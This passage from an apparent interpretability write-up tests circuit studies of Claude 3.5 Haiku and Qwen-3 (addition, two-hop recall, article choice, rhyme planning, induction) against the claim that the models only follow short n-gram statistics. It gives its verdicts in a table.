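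"Aunt Sally" is also a poor choice for a conflict prompt because it is a common phrase and the name of a traditional English pub game. Corpus counts might favour "Sally" after "Aunt" even without the prompt's first sentence. With a name that rarely follows "Aunt", or a repeated sequence of random tokens, the corpus and the prompt would favour different next tokens.

### Verdicts on the three claims

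None of these studies reports an n-gram baseline, so the statistical claim is untested in every case, although a proxy corpus would be good enough to test it for many of these prompts. The result in the mechanism column can also change with the feature dictionary, as the two graphs of the MIT licence showed.

| Circuit | Input claim: only the last few tokens matter | Statistical claim: the output follows corpus n-gram frequencies | Mechanism claim: a direct path or stored per-token table makes the prediction |
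|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Claude 3.5 Haiku | False for a bigram; a 5-gram window may hold the whole sum in the short prompt | Not tested | Partly true: there is a stored table, but pairs of digits index it |
| Two-hop recall, Claude 3.5 Haiku | False for a bigram; interventions on "capital" also count against short windows | Not tested | Mixed: a "Texas" step and a direct route whose share is unknown |
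| "A" or "an", Qwen-3 0.6B and 1.7B | Not tested | Not tested with counts; always choosing "a" fits a bigram baseline | Not tested |
| "A" or "an", Qwen-3 14B | False for a bigram; longer windows not tested | Not tested with counts; correct "an" answers go against the general preference for "a" | A direct link from the planned word to the article isn't enough |
| Rhyme planning, Claude 3.5 Haiku | False for windows of up to six tokens | Not tested | False for a table indexed by the last token; features at the line break affect the rhyme |
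| Induction, Claude 3.5 Haiku | False if the model uses induction; the graph alone doesn't test it | Not tested; "Aunt Sally" may also be common in the corpus | No stored pair is needed, but the graph omits the matching step |
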